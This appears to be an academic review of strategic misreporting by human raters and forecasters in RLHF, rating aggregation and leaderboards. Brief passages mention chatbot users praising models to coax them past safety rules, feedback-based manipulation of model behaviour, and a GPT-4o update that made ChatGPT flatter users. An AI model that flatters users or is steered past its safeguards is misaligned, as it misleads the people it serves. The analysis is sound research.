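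These results differ mainly in what the developer does with the scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that as the developer relaxes the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training puts all the probability on the Borda winner. A lie that lifts an answer from second place to first then switches the model's output entirely to that answer. If the model instead samples answers according to the raters' support, reaching first place does not give an answer all the probability. Developers usually keep some penalty, so real chatbots probably fall between the two cases.

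The assumption that raters' preferences never waver also matters, because someone who prefers an answer only 70% of the time would gain by choosing it every time, which would mildly exaggerate their preference.

### Evidence or authority

Whether misreporting is a fault depends on what the designers wanted from the rater. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them freely. Under the evidence model, raters supply information about facts or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, raters' choices count because of who the raters are, and the designers have a reason to follow those choices even if they disagree.

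Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone rater has authority just by being a rater. A group of raters can gain authority if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature.

A contractor who follows a guideline fits the extension model. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also screened prospective contractors for agreement with the researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. A contractor who tilts comparisons towards personal taste does the job badly, and the developer may discard the work. But this is true only if the guideline is clear. Coyne points out that in its InstructGPT instructions, OpenAI asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers without specifying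 whose idea of these qualities should apply. A contractor who used their own idea of helpfulness may not have misreported.

The fact-checker's role is to give evidence. If they mark a correct medication dosage as wrong because they dislike the manufacturer, they are giving false evidence, and being representative of the public would not excuse it. But a factual topic can also raise a question of policy, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne assigns that question to the authority model. The fact-checker can give evidence about who won, but has no special standing on whether the chatbot should say so.

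Moral judgements are harder to classify. A rater who decides whether an answer is offensive may be giving evidence about the community's standards, in which case exaggerating would mislead the developer about those standards. Coyne rules out the evidence model for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no shared standard settles the matter, leaving a choice between extension and authority. The same rater might therefore be a survey respondent for one prompt and a voter for the next, and could not tell which from the instruction "choose the less harmful answer".

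A user who clicks thumbs-down gives evidence that one person disliked one answer. Under Coyne's conditions this user has no authority, because people who click are not a representative sample and the developer has not agreed to follow them. The click can still influence the model, as such clicks probably did in the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. A user might therefore mark down a good answer in the hope of making the chatbot less cautious for everyone. That click is false if the button means "I disliked this answer" but sincere if it means "give fewer answers like this", and a bare thumbs-down symbol could mean either.

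Suppose a developer does recruit a representative panel and promises to follow its average, and Cleo reports 1 although she wants 0.9. If the developer asked her to cast a vote between 0 and 1, she has not broken a rule or misstated a fact. Voters often abandon a favourite who cannot win, and few people call that lying. But if the developer asked how blunt she thinks the chatbot should be, her answer is false, even though the system uses it in the same way.

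Exaggeration can harm other people, but that objection is not enough to separate it from ordinary voting, because honest votes also harm whoever loses. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe self-serving misreports as harming others, and Rater 2's loss is a clear example. In the averaging game, however, exaggeration also reduced the total distance from the ideal points.

Unequal influence is a more serious problem. If only Cleo exaggerates, the result rises from 0.5 to 0.533, further from what Ana and Ben want. The panel has authority because it represents the population, and it does this less well if members who understand the averaging rule have more influence than those who don't. This counts more against the rule than against Cleo, because the developer chose a rule that rewards exaggeration.

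Coyne says that a panel with the right to decide what counts as harmful must still hold a reasonable view of harmfulness. A member who labels a harmless answer harmful to help a rival answer oversteps that right. Coyne also discusses the philosopher David Estlund's argument that people should comply with jury verdicts partly because juries tend to find the truth. If people should follow a rating panel for the same reason, its members owe the developer their honest judgement, and strategic reports weaken the case for following them. Coyne recommends a separate feedback process for each kind of question, and raters would then at least know whether the developer wants their judgement or their vote.

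## Why rewarding accuracy does not control the second aim

One argument holds that accuracy-based weights also keep result-seeking experts honest. Experts can move the result only in proportion to their share of the weight, they gain share only by being accurate, and they are most accurate when they report what they believe. An expert who exaggerates today will have less influence tomorrow, so anyone who cares about the result for long enough should tell the truth. Hao and Duan (2024) rely on this argument when they assume that raters who want influence will want weight.

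An expert needs some share of the weight to move a weighted average, but their influence in a round depends on the share they bring into it. The report they give in that round changes only later shares, so an exaggeration takes full effect before the system can penalise it.

Whether experts must be accurate to gain weight depends on what the system can observe. If nobody learns the outcome, the system has to judge experts in some other way, often by how well they agree with each other. Hao and Duan (2026) analyse expectation-maximisation, a standard technique of this kind that estimates the right answers and each worker's reliability together from the reports alone. They show that a worker who expects the others to agree on an answer can gain weight by giving that answer, whatever the worker believes. In their worst case, one worker is always right, all the others always give the opposite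 answer, and the system outputs the majority's answer in every round. A group of experts who want a particular result could exploit such a system by all giving the same answer.

Even when events are known, experts only have to be accurate relative to their rivals. A report that differs from an expert's belief by d adds d² to the expert's expected quadratic loss. Suppose an expert's honest forecasts would lose 0.04 less per round than the rivals' do. Under the repaired rule of Freeman and colleagues, this expert can exaggerate by 0.2 every round and, on average, keep the same share.

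The conclusion that honesty benefits result-seekers has a further problem. Suppose an expert's belief always matches the average of the other experts' reports. If this expert reports honestly, the result is the same whether their share of the weight is 0.1 or 0.9. A larger share helps them only if they sometimes report something other than their belief, so a result-seeker in this position who always stayed honest to protect their share would gain nothing from it.

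### What an exaggeration buys and what it costs

Freeman and colleagues leave the result out of the expert's utility. The algebra below adds it and is not in their paper. Let an expert have share p, belief b and report r, and let m be the weighted average of the other experts' reports. The result is then pr + (1 − p)m. The expert wants the result to be a, loses (result − a)² if it differs, and values each unit of next-round share at v.

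Under the repaired rule, moving a report away from the belief lowers the expected next share by ηp(1 − p)(r − b)². The expert therefore chooses r to minimise

(pr + (1 − p)m − a)² + vηp(1 − p)(r − b)².

The first term is the cost of an unwelcome result and the second is the cost of lost share. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = b + (a − R) / (p + vη(1 − p)),

where R = pb + (1 − p)m is the result if the expert tells the truth. If this number is off the scale, the expert reports the nearer end. An expert who doesn't know what the others will report can put their expected average in place of m.

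The expert is honest only if the truthful result is already the one they want. Otherwise, a higher v or η shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it. This is because an expert who exaggerates slightly loses almost no share, since the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the truth, while the exaggeration's effect on the result is proportional to that distance.

Freeman and colleagues' learning-rate formula gives η = 0.048 for ten experts and 1,000 rounds. Suppose an expert with a share of 0.1 believes 0.5 but wants the result to be 0.6, and the others report 0.5.

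| Value of share, v | Best report | Result | Expected loss of share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.550 | 0.00108 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.519 | 0.00015 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.502 | 0.000002 |

The discipline works if v, the value the expert places on share, is high enough. An expert who wants share only to move the result gains about 0.05 per unit of share in each future round in which they report 1, because an extra 0.01 of share reduces the squared distance by about 0.0005. A v of 1 therefore corresponds to about 20 such rounds, a v of 10 to about 200, and a v of 100 to about 2,000, which is twice the length of the run. An expert with v = 100 would need some other reason to want share, such as pay or professional standing.

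The exaggeration depends on the gap between the result the expert prefers and the result of reporting truthfully, not on the gap between the expert's preference and belief. Even an expert who only wants the forecast to be right will therefore exaggerate. Suppose the expert believes 0.7, wants the forecast to be 0.7, and has a share of 0.1, while the others report 0.5. If the expert reports truthfully, the forecast is 0.52. With v = 10, the formula gives slightly more than 1, so the expert reports 1. The expert does not want to mislead anyone, but thinks the others are wrong and has only a tenth of the weight to correct them.

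The penalty also weakens as an expert's share grows. With v = 10 in the first example, an expert with a share of 0.1 moves the result by 0.019 of the 0.1 they want. With a share of 0.5 they move it by 0.068, and with a share of 0.9 by 0.095. Part of this increase comes from the greater influence of a larger share, but the factor 1 − p also shrinks the penalty. The rule compares each expert with the weighted average, so an expert with 90% of the weight is compared mostly with themselves.

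Accuracy weighting is meant to concentrate weight on the most accurate experts. Hao and Duan report that in a simulation with five workers and 500 rounds, the most accurate worker ended with over 90% of the weight. If that worker also cares about the result, the threat of losing some of that share has little effect on them when they have the most influence.

### Slow penalties, last rounds and saved weight

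In the example, the largest possible exaggeration reduces the expert's share by about 1%. If they report 1 in every round on events with even odds, while the others report 0.5, their expected share takes about 60 rounds to halve.

The operator could enlarge the penalty by raising η, but a small η keeps the forecast from overreacting to luck. With v = 1, η would have to rise tenfold, to 0.48, to bring the report down from 1 to 0.69. The regret bound, (ln K)/η + ηT, would then rise from about 96 to about 485 over the 1,000 rounds. Someone who always reports 0.5 loses only 250, so the bound would no longer guarantee anything useful.

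The recommended η also falls as the run gets longer. With a hundred times as many rounds, it is a tenth as large. A longer run does help accuracy weighting in the early rounds, because experts have more rounds left in which to use their share, so v is higher and a patient expert would exaggerate less. However, v falls as the end approaches.

In the last round, the expert has no future share to lose, so v is zero. The expert's best report is then the one that puts the average on their ideal point, as it was for Ana, Ben and Cleo when they set the chatbot's bluntness. The problem starts well before the last round. In the example, the best report is 1 whenever v is below about 2.3, which at 0.05 per round covers roughly the last 45 rounds. An expert's own last round may also come before the system's, for example when a rater's contract ends or a campaign's election is over.

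An expert can also earn weight through honest reports and use it later to influence an outcome. Economists have studied this pattern since Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), which models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person can show reliability only through actions, so they benefit from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations, they then benefit from exploiting that reputation. A long record of accuracy is therefore consistent with both an honest expert and a result-seeker who is waiting for the right moment.

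The repaired rule allows this. Suppose an expert starts with a share of 0.1 and, by forecasting honestly, loses 0.1 less per round than the rivals. After roughly 170 rounds, the expert's share reaches 0.2. If a question then comes up on which everyone believes the probability is 0.5 and the expert wants the result to be 0.6, reporting 1 produces exactly 0.6. After 20 rounds of such reports, the expert's expected share is still about 0.16, enough to move the result to 0.58.

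A theorem in Hao and Duan's 2026 paper gives the longest time a more accurate newcomer needs to overtake an established worker in weight. Hao and Duan offer it as evidence that their system adapts quickly. Suppose the established worker has nine times the newcomer's weight and then starts reporting 1 on events with even odds, which adds 0.25 to the worker's expected loss in each round. With ten workers and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 195 rounds, or nearly four years if the platform updates weekly, as they suggest it might.

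Building up a reputation for honesty and then exploiting it is not always the best plan, however. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026) studied a seller of refurbished phones who has a public honesty score and wants the highest average sales over an unlimited period. The score rises when the seller admits a fault, falls when a buyer discovers a concealed one, and stays the same when a lie goes undiscovered. Arcaklioglu and Eksin proved that when the score adjusts slowly, no plan, including repeatedly raising the score and running it down, does better than holding it at a single level.

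The proof assumes that the seller can switch between honesty and lying at no cost and that demand is steady. In the paper's simulations, alternating between the two is profitable when demand is seasonal. Many result-seekers resemble the seasonal seller. A campaign may care a great deal about one election forecast and not at all about the routine questions before it, so it has good reason to answer those accurately and use the influence it gains to sway the election forecast. The seller also has no last round, unlike a forecaster in a contest that ends. Alternating is least likely to benefit a rater who cares equally about every round and expects to continue indefinitely.

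### From influence to weight in Hao and Duan's model

Hao and Duan's 2024 paper opens with two examples of strategic reporting. In one, a user rates a chatbot 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating towards the score they think the chatbot deserves. In the other, a weather forecaster overstates the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan attribute to a wish to influence the final prediction. Both people accept a worse accuracy score to change the result.

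The raters in the mathematical model would do neither, because they care only about their total raw weight, and exaggeration would lower it in expectation. The usual update multiplies each raw weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the loss. The loss is the squared gap between the rater's report and the answer customers turn out to prefer (recorded as 0 or 1), averaged over all the prompts in the round.

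The model also treats a preference as a belief. It assumes that a rater who prefers the first answer with strength 0.8 also thinks customers will prefer it with probability 0.8. This leaves out raters who know their taste differs from the customers'. Suppose a rater prefers a blunt answer with strength 0.9 but thinks customers will choose it only 40% of the time. This rater maximises their weight by reporting 0.4. That report is useful to a developer who wants to know what customers like, but it hides the rater's own preference from a developer who wants to learn it.

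For N raters and T rounds, Hao and Duan set the learning rate to (2/3)√(2 ln N / T) and prove that

regret ≤ 3√(T ln N / 2).

This is about 2.1√(T ln N), close to the bound for the repaired rule. With 100 raters, it takes about 330 rounds for the bound per round to fall below 0.25, the loss from always reporting 0.5. With weekly updates, that is more than six years, although a worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic.

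Their simulations used a task in which a language model summarises Reddit posts. The raters' preferences and the customers' verdicts were random numbers. In a run with five raters and 100 rounds, the weights came to reflect the raters' accuracy. With 100 raters, the regret per round fell towards zero, while it stayed well above zero for a plain average and the median. The simulations therefore test how well the weights follow accuracy, but not how raters behave when they care about the summaries.

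The incentive guarantee is also narrower than it appears, because it relies on the multiplicative update, which fails slightly for experts who seek weight share. Hao and Duan note that relative weights matter in the aggregate, but the raters in their model add up raw weights.

### The 2026 version and tasks with a checkable answer

In the 2026 version, Hao and Duan describe the motive as "influence or payment". They drop the example of the 0-or-10 rating and add one about Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who lie in screening questions, such as by claiming to own a particular device, to get better-paid tasks. These workers want money and don't care what the requester concludes. If a platform pays in proportion to weight, it is natural to say that they want to maximise weight.

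The worker who lies in the paper's example has the same motive. Suppose the platform gives a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting honestly and 0.6 from reporting 0.8. The quadratic update removes this incentive to lie. The guarantee also covers workers whose utility is any increasing function of their expected total weight, but Hao and Duan say it is hard to extend to utilities that depend on the path the weight takes. A bonus for workers who end up above some threshold might therefore bring the incentive back.

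Restricting the model to checkable tasks makes its other half more plausible. Whether a road was congested or a radio channel was busy is a matter of fact, so a worker's number really is a belief. The check doesn't have to be perfect. If it gives the wrong answer with probability ε, a worker's best report is at most ε away from their belief, and the regret per round rises by at most 2ε. With road sensors that are wrong 2% of the time, the report would be off by at most 0.02.

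Hao and Duan tested the method by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify radio channels as busy or idle. The data covered about 500,000 transmissions on four channels, and the workers' beliefs came from radio measurements with different amounts of noise and bias. In each of 20 rounds, they combined the workers' reports in several ways, trained a copy of the model on each set of combined reports, and tested it on 5,000 new examples. Their method had the highest win rate, which is the fraction of examples that the trained model gets right and the original GPT-2 gets wrong. This measure overstates the improvement from training because it ignores examples that the original got right and the trained model gets wrong. The experiment also included nobody with a stake in whether a channel appeared busy.

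Kleine Buening and colleagues object that raters care about how the trained model behaves, not about intermediate estimates of their preferences. Their objection to the 2024 paper is, if anything, too mild, because the utility in that paper includes only weight and not even an estimate of preferences. They study offline RLHF, which has no later round in which a rater could lose influence, so v is zero and a penalty on future weight can't deter anyone.

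The best reply is that the two papers deal with different tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues study raters with different tastes, and no event shows whose taste is correct. To weight these raters by accuracy, a developer would first have to decide whose judgement counts as the right answer, which would settle most of the question the raters were supposed to answer. Accuracy weighting is meant for questions whose answers can be checked against events. It works as Hao and Duan say for a worker who is paid to report traffic and doesn't care where the congestion is.

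However, people can have a personal interest in the outcome even when their answers can be checked. Suppose a resident reports congestion on an empty road so that a navigation app will send drivers down another street. Road sensors may show the next day that the report was false, and the system will then give the resident's reports less weight, but the drivers will already have taken the other route. The resident got what they wanted even though the question had a clear factual answer and the system scored it properly. The reply therefore works only for tasks that are checkable and in which the people reporting have no personal stake.

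### Why the median looks honest in one model and dishonest in another

The median of the reports is a common alternative to an average. It makes honesty the best strategy for experts who care about the result and have single-peaked preferences over it. Hao and Duan's 2024 paper proves that the median does not make honesty the best strategy for experts who want something different.

Ana, Ben and Cleo want a bluntness of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so the median of their honest reports is Ben's 0.4. The table shows what happens if Ana changes her report and the others stay honest.

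| Ana's report | Median | Distance from Ana's ideal point | Whose report the system uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (honest) | 0.4 | 0.2 | Ben's |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Ben's |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Ana's |

If Ana is result-seeking, she gains nothing by exaggerating downwards, and reporting 0.5 moves the result away from what she wants. But suppose she wants the system to use her own report, perhaps because her reputation or pay depends on it. She is then selected if she reports 0.5 but not if she reports honestly. In Hao and Duan's 2024 model, a rater's weight under the median is the chance of being selected, so Ana has a reason to lie.

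They find that the raters all end up reporting the same number. Each then has an equal chance of being selected, and a rater who reported a different number would have no chance. The shared number can be anything. For example, Ana, Ben and Cleo could all report 0.7 even though none of them wants that number.

Accuracy weighting makes honesty the best policy for people who want weight, but it rewards exaggeration by people who want to move the result. The incentives are reversed under the median, so a developer who replaces one rule with the other because "raters are strategic" may make matters worse. Hao and Duan's 2024 paper describes raters who want to move the aggregate, but then rejects the median because it fails for raters who want to be selected.

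The 2026 version is more careful. Hao and Duan now cite the classical result that the median is truthful for people with a single ideal point, and their formal objection to it is only about regret. Even if everyone is honest, the median ignores who has been right in the past. In their proof, one worker is always right while the median is badly wrong in every round, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The conclusion still lists the median as not truthful, although the paper no longer contains a proof of this. In the GPT-2 tests, the median was the best of the rival methods.

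The complaint about regret is serious for traffic reports, where the platform wants to learn which workers to trust. It doesn't apply to ratings of a chatbot's bluntness, because no event shows that a rating of 0.4 was wrong, so there is no most accurate rater to compare the system with.

The median does not turn result-seekers into good forecasters either, because it leads them to report their ideal points truthfully. The resident who wants drivers to avoid an empty street would report the level of congestion they want the app to show. If most of the people reporting live on that street, the app will show congestion that isn't there. The median does better with the expert who believed 0.7 and wanted the forecast to be 0.7. That expert's ideal point matches their belief, so their best report under the median is 0.7 instead of 1.

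## What raters and forecasters do when they care about the result

Exaggeration does more damage when more people want to influence the result, and papers on strategic feedback usually assume that many do. Hao and Duan (2026) write that recent studies find workers may misreport to gain influence or payment. Of the four works they cite for this claim, three propose payment schemes and one applies social choice theory to AI alignment. Their examples of actual behaviour are the weather forecasters and the Mechanical Turk workers who lied in screening questions, and neither group was rating a chatbot's answers.

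Very few observations support the claim that raters typically give ratings to steer the model. Studies of paid raters suggest that their ratings reflect unsettled opinions more than strategy, and ordinary users mostly seem to want a better answer in the current conversation. The clearest strategic behaviour comes from people with a stake in a public result, such as an election.

Even the screening evidence is easy to overinterpret. Hao and Duan cite a study by Chandler and Paolacci (2017) whose subtitle begins "When most prescreening responses are honest but most study participants are impostors". Both can be true if few people qualify. If 20 of 1,000 workers own a rare device and 5% of the other 980 falsely claim to, almost everyone has told the truth, but 49 of the 69 people admitted to the study, or 71%, are impostors.

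### The wet bias of weather forecasters

Forecasters tend to overstate small chances of rain, a habit known as the wet bias. Hao and Duan attribute it to a wish for influence. They cite Roughgarden and Schrijvers, who call the bias deliberate but don't mention influence. In the original study, *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), Bickel and Kim compared the forecasts on The Weather Channel's website with recorded rainfall at 42 US locations between November 2004 and January 2006.

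When the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2%, and it rained 18.0% of the time.

The forecasters were editing computer guidance for a forecast that their own employer published, not competing for weight in a combined forecast. Bickel and Kim suspect that the editing software was the cause. Forecasters could change the percentage only by changing the description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". The software then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that fitted the new words. It counted anything up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated all dry percentages as nearly equivalent.

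The computer could also produce a wet bias without human editing. Staff rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead, yet the eight-day forecasts were too high by 5.2 percentage points on average, as were the same-day forecasts. The seven-day forecasts were slightly too low.

Bickel and Kim found that human editing made the forecasts more skilful overall but added bias at the low end. They didn't measure motives, so some forecasters may have overstated the chance of rain to avoid angering viewers. The same-day bias was 8.6 points from April to September and 2.9 points in the other months. Forecasters may have been more cautious when more people were outdoors, but they probably also added isolated storms most often in summer.

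A larger follow-up makes a general motive less likely. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked almost 13 million forecasts for 734 US weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The table shows the average next-day forecast probability of rain minus how often it rained, in percentage points.

| Provider | October–March | April–September |
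|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| National Weather Service | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| CustomWeather | −3.0 | −6.4 |

The Weather Channel's summer bias had nearly disappeared, and its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too dry in both seasons. The Weather Service and CustomWeather understated the chance of rain throughout. Some of the Weather Service's understatement may come from the way Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as zero, since it seldom displayed a 10% chance. Still, CustomWeather should have had a wet bias too if addressing the public generally led forecasters to exaggerate the chance of rain.

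The data suggest that some of one company's forecasts were biased, and software probably contributed. The forecasters may also have wanted to please or protect their audience. Neither study contains evidence that forecasters tried to influence a combined prediction.

### Paid contractors

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, produce RLHF labels inside managed operations. How far they can influence the result depends on the developer. OpenAI screened the InstructGPT contractors for agreement with its researchers, so applicants who followed their own taste risked not being hired.

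Anthropic did nearly the opposite in 2022. Coyne quotes its researchers as saying they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned a small number for very poor work, but did not filter by agreement. A worker with strong views could apply them without misreporting anything.

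A rater who wants to steer a model deliberately needs a reasonably firm idea of what they want from it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty participants, recruited through the research site Prolific, chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. On a fifth of the trials, four per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

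Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. One had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant saw an answer claiming that Lucifer was a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

The figure of 91% of swaps undetected overstates how many people were fooled. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected during the task described the trick afterwards. The participants also had no stake in the answers. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of swaps involving their own moral and political attitudes. A rater with a cause might therefore notice more than these participants, who behaved like people choosing between two unfamiliar texts without much commitment to either.

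Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same weakness in existing data from PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful prompts were. They found pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure includes some pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful.

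In 44 of the PRISM cases, the two items were identical. The researchers judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of these and had formed one on the spot in another 14. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a routine greeting three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

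Most ratings were steadier than this. For the PluriHarms pairs that differed only in wording, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

Removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not account for all of these changes.

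The paper's abstract also presents a shift of over 13 points in the average rating as an effect of filtering. But in the detailed results, 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Someone trying to make a chatbot more cautious would have no reason to score the same greeting 10 and then 100, or to call one version of a dangerous request harmless. These cases fit a rater without a settled view much better than a strategic one. Inattention could also explain them, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

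Consistency does not prove honesty, however. Suppose one rater wants a stricter chatbot and gives 100 to every doubtful prompt, while another is honestly unsure and gives similar prompts 40 and 60. A filter for consistency would keep the exaggerator and might remove the honest rater. Such exaggeration could also explain part of the gap between the two halves, since people who score everything near the top of the scale have little room to vary. Ideology and demographics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, but this doesn't rule out partisan exaggeration, because a partisan who always exaggerates is consistent.

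Developers might not notice a moderate amount of deliberate misreporting. Wu randomly swapped some labels in a public preference dataset, then trained a smaller and a larger reward model on it. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers took swaps of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Random swaps push in no particular direction, so the experiment doesn't measure what raters with a common aim could achieve. Still, the results mean that an absence of reported sabotage is weak evidence that contractors are honest.

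### Ordinary users

People who use a chatbot have more reason than contractors to care how it behaves, and less reason to rate it carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, address the second problem. They consider users who occasionally see two answers to their own question and click the one they prefer. If a share p of the population prefers the answer from model A, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

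1/2 + η(p − 1/2).

If 90% of people prefer model A's answers to model B's, a fully attentive user (η = 1) chooses A 90% of the time, a half-attentive user 70%, and someone clicking at random 50%. A developer can therefore pair a strong model with a weaker one and estimate each user's attentiveness from how often they choose the stronger model's answers.

Cai and Li assumed this behaviour rather than observing it. They simulated 400 users making 50 choices each, with a reward model standing in for the attentive users and coin tosses for the careless ones. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over the starting model by between one and six percentage points in the four main comparisons. The filter gave no gain when both answers came from the same model, which made attentive and careless users look alike. The simulations show that the filter can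 find careless users if real people fit the formula, but they don't measure how much effort real people make.

The formula also cannot represent a user who wants to influence the result. Someone who always chooses the weaker model's answers because they are shorter would need a negative η, which the formula does not allow. The closest fit is zero, so the filter would treat a strong preference as random clicking. A user who always chooses the stronger model's answers out of loyalty to its maker would appear fully attentive.

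Real conversations give some idea of what users want. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied logs from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models, and WildChat, a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of the messages in the later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative, such as pointing out a mistake or rephrasing the request.

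The researchers read the Arena conversations that did contain praise and found that many of these users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and were encouraging it to continue. The researchers gave no count. These users were trying to influence the next reply, and there is no sign in the logs that they were thinking about future versions of the model. A developer who trains on the praise may still teach the model to comply with harmful requests, much as thumbs-up clicks probably made ChatGPT more flattering.

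Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user's feedback can change how a model behaves for everyone, so a user could give feedback to influence the answers other people get.

### People with a stake in the result

Companies that sell chatbots have an interest in public rankings because a high place brings publicity, users and sometimes funding. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into a ranking with the same statistical model that RLHF uses for raters' comparisons.

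*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 real votes on 55 models. The simulations allowed up to 10,000 extra votes (about 10% of the total) or ten extra copies of a model.

| Kind of manipulation | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | 20 places |
| Choice of prompts, with honest votes | 15 places |
| Entering copies of existing models | 15 places |
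| Copies and choice of prompts together | 45 places |

The last figure is exceptional, as only nine of the models rose more than ten places under the combined method. Dishonest voting lifted 23 models that far. Gains of two or three places often took less than 2% of the votes. Even without manipulation, including or leaving out one company's family of models shifted other models by up to four places.

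Earlier simulations also showed that Chatbot Arena was vulnerable to manipulation. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that hundreds of votes could raise a model's rank. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that altering the ranking would take about a thousand votes.

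Moving the ranking on a larger site takes proportionally more votes. Fleisig and colleagues note that LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so 2% would now be 100,000. For ethical reasons, they did not try to manipulate the live site, and their main results assume that a dishonest voter can tell which models wrote the answers. The study therefore measures how far someone could move such a ranking, but gives no evidence that anyone has done so.

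There is some evidence that companies adapt to the ranking in other ways. Singh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had benefited from testing models on the site before release and from unequal access to its data. Fleisig and colleagues note that the extent of the problem is disputed.

The second row of the table shows that someone who asks only the kinds of question a favourite model answers well can raise its rank by up to 15 places while voting honestly every time. This is a problem for the theory of truthful reporting, because a rule that made honest voting everyone's best strategy would not prevent manipulation through the choice of questions.

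Real elections show how people actually behave, which the simulations cannot. The Pacific state of Kiribati has used the Borda count, a voting rule that works like pooled comparisons, in some of its elections. According to research cited by Fleisig and colleagues, people there have voted strategically and nominated extra candidates to help a favourite, and both tactics worked. People use the same tactics in neighbouring Nauru, apparently with much less success, under a variant that gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. When Fleisig and colleagues applied a similar weighting to the chatbot ranking, entering copies raised a chatbot by at most 8 places instead of 15, although the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

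Prediction markets allow a more controlled test. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment in which some traders had an extra incentive to push the price up. These traders made higher offers, but the others compensated by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market price remained as accurate as it was without manipulators.

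Manipulation lasts longer outside the laboratory. For *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed trades that moved the price in 817 online markets, choosing the direction at random, and then recorded prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities were harder to move. Because the researchers did the manipulating themselves, the experiment measures how well markets resist manipulation, not how often people attempt it.

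Markets resist manipulation as well as they do because a trader who thinks the price is wrong can make money by correcting it. When ratings are averaged, though, nobody earns anything by correcting an exaggerated one. Other raters can offset it only by exaggerating in the opposite direction, and only if they care enough about the result.

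## Payments that cancel the gain from moving the result

An organiser can remove the motive for manipulation by setting payments so that anyone who moves the result by misreporting loses at least as much as the change is worth to them. To set these payments, the organiser must either know what the change is worth to people or get them to report it honestly.

### What an unpaid expert can credibly say

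An expert with a stake in a decision can pass on some information even if nobody pays for it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that listeners can trust such an expert only to say which broad range the truth falls in, and that these ranges widen as the two sides' interests diverge.

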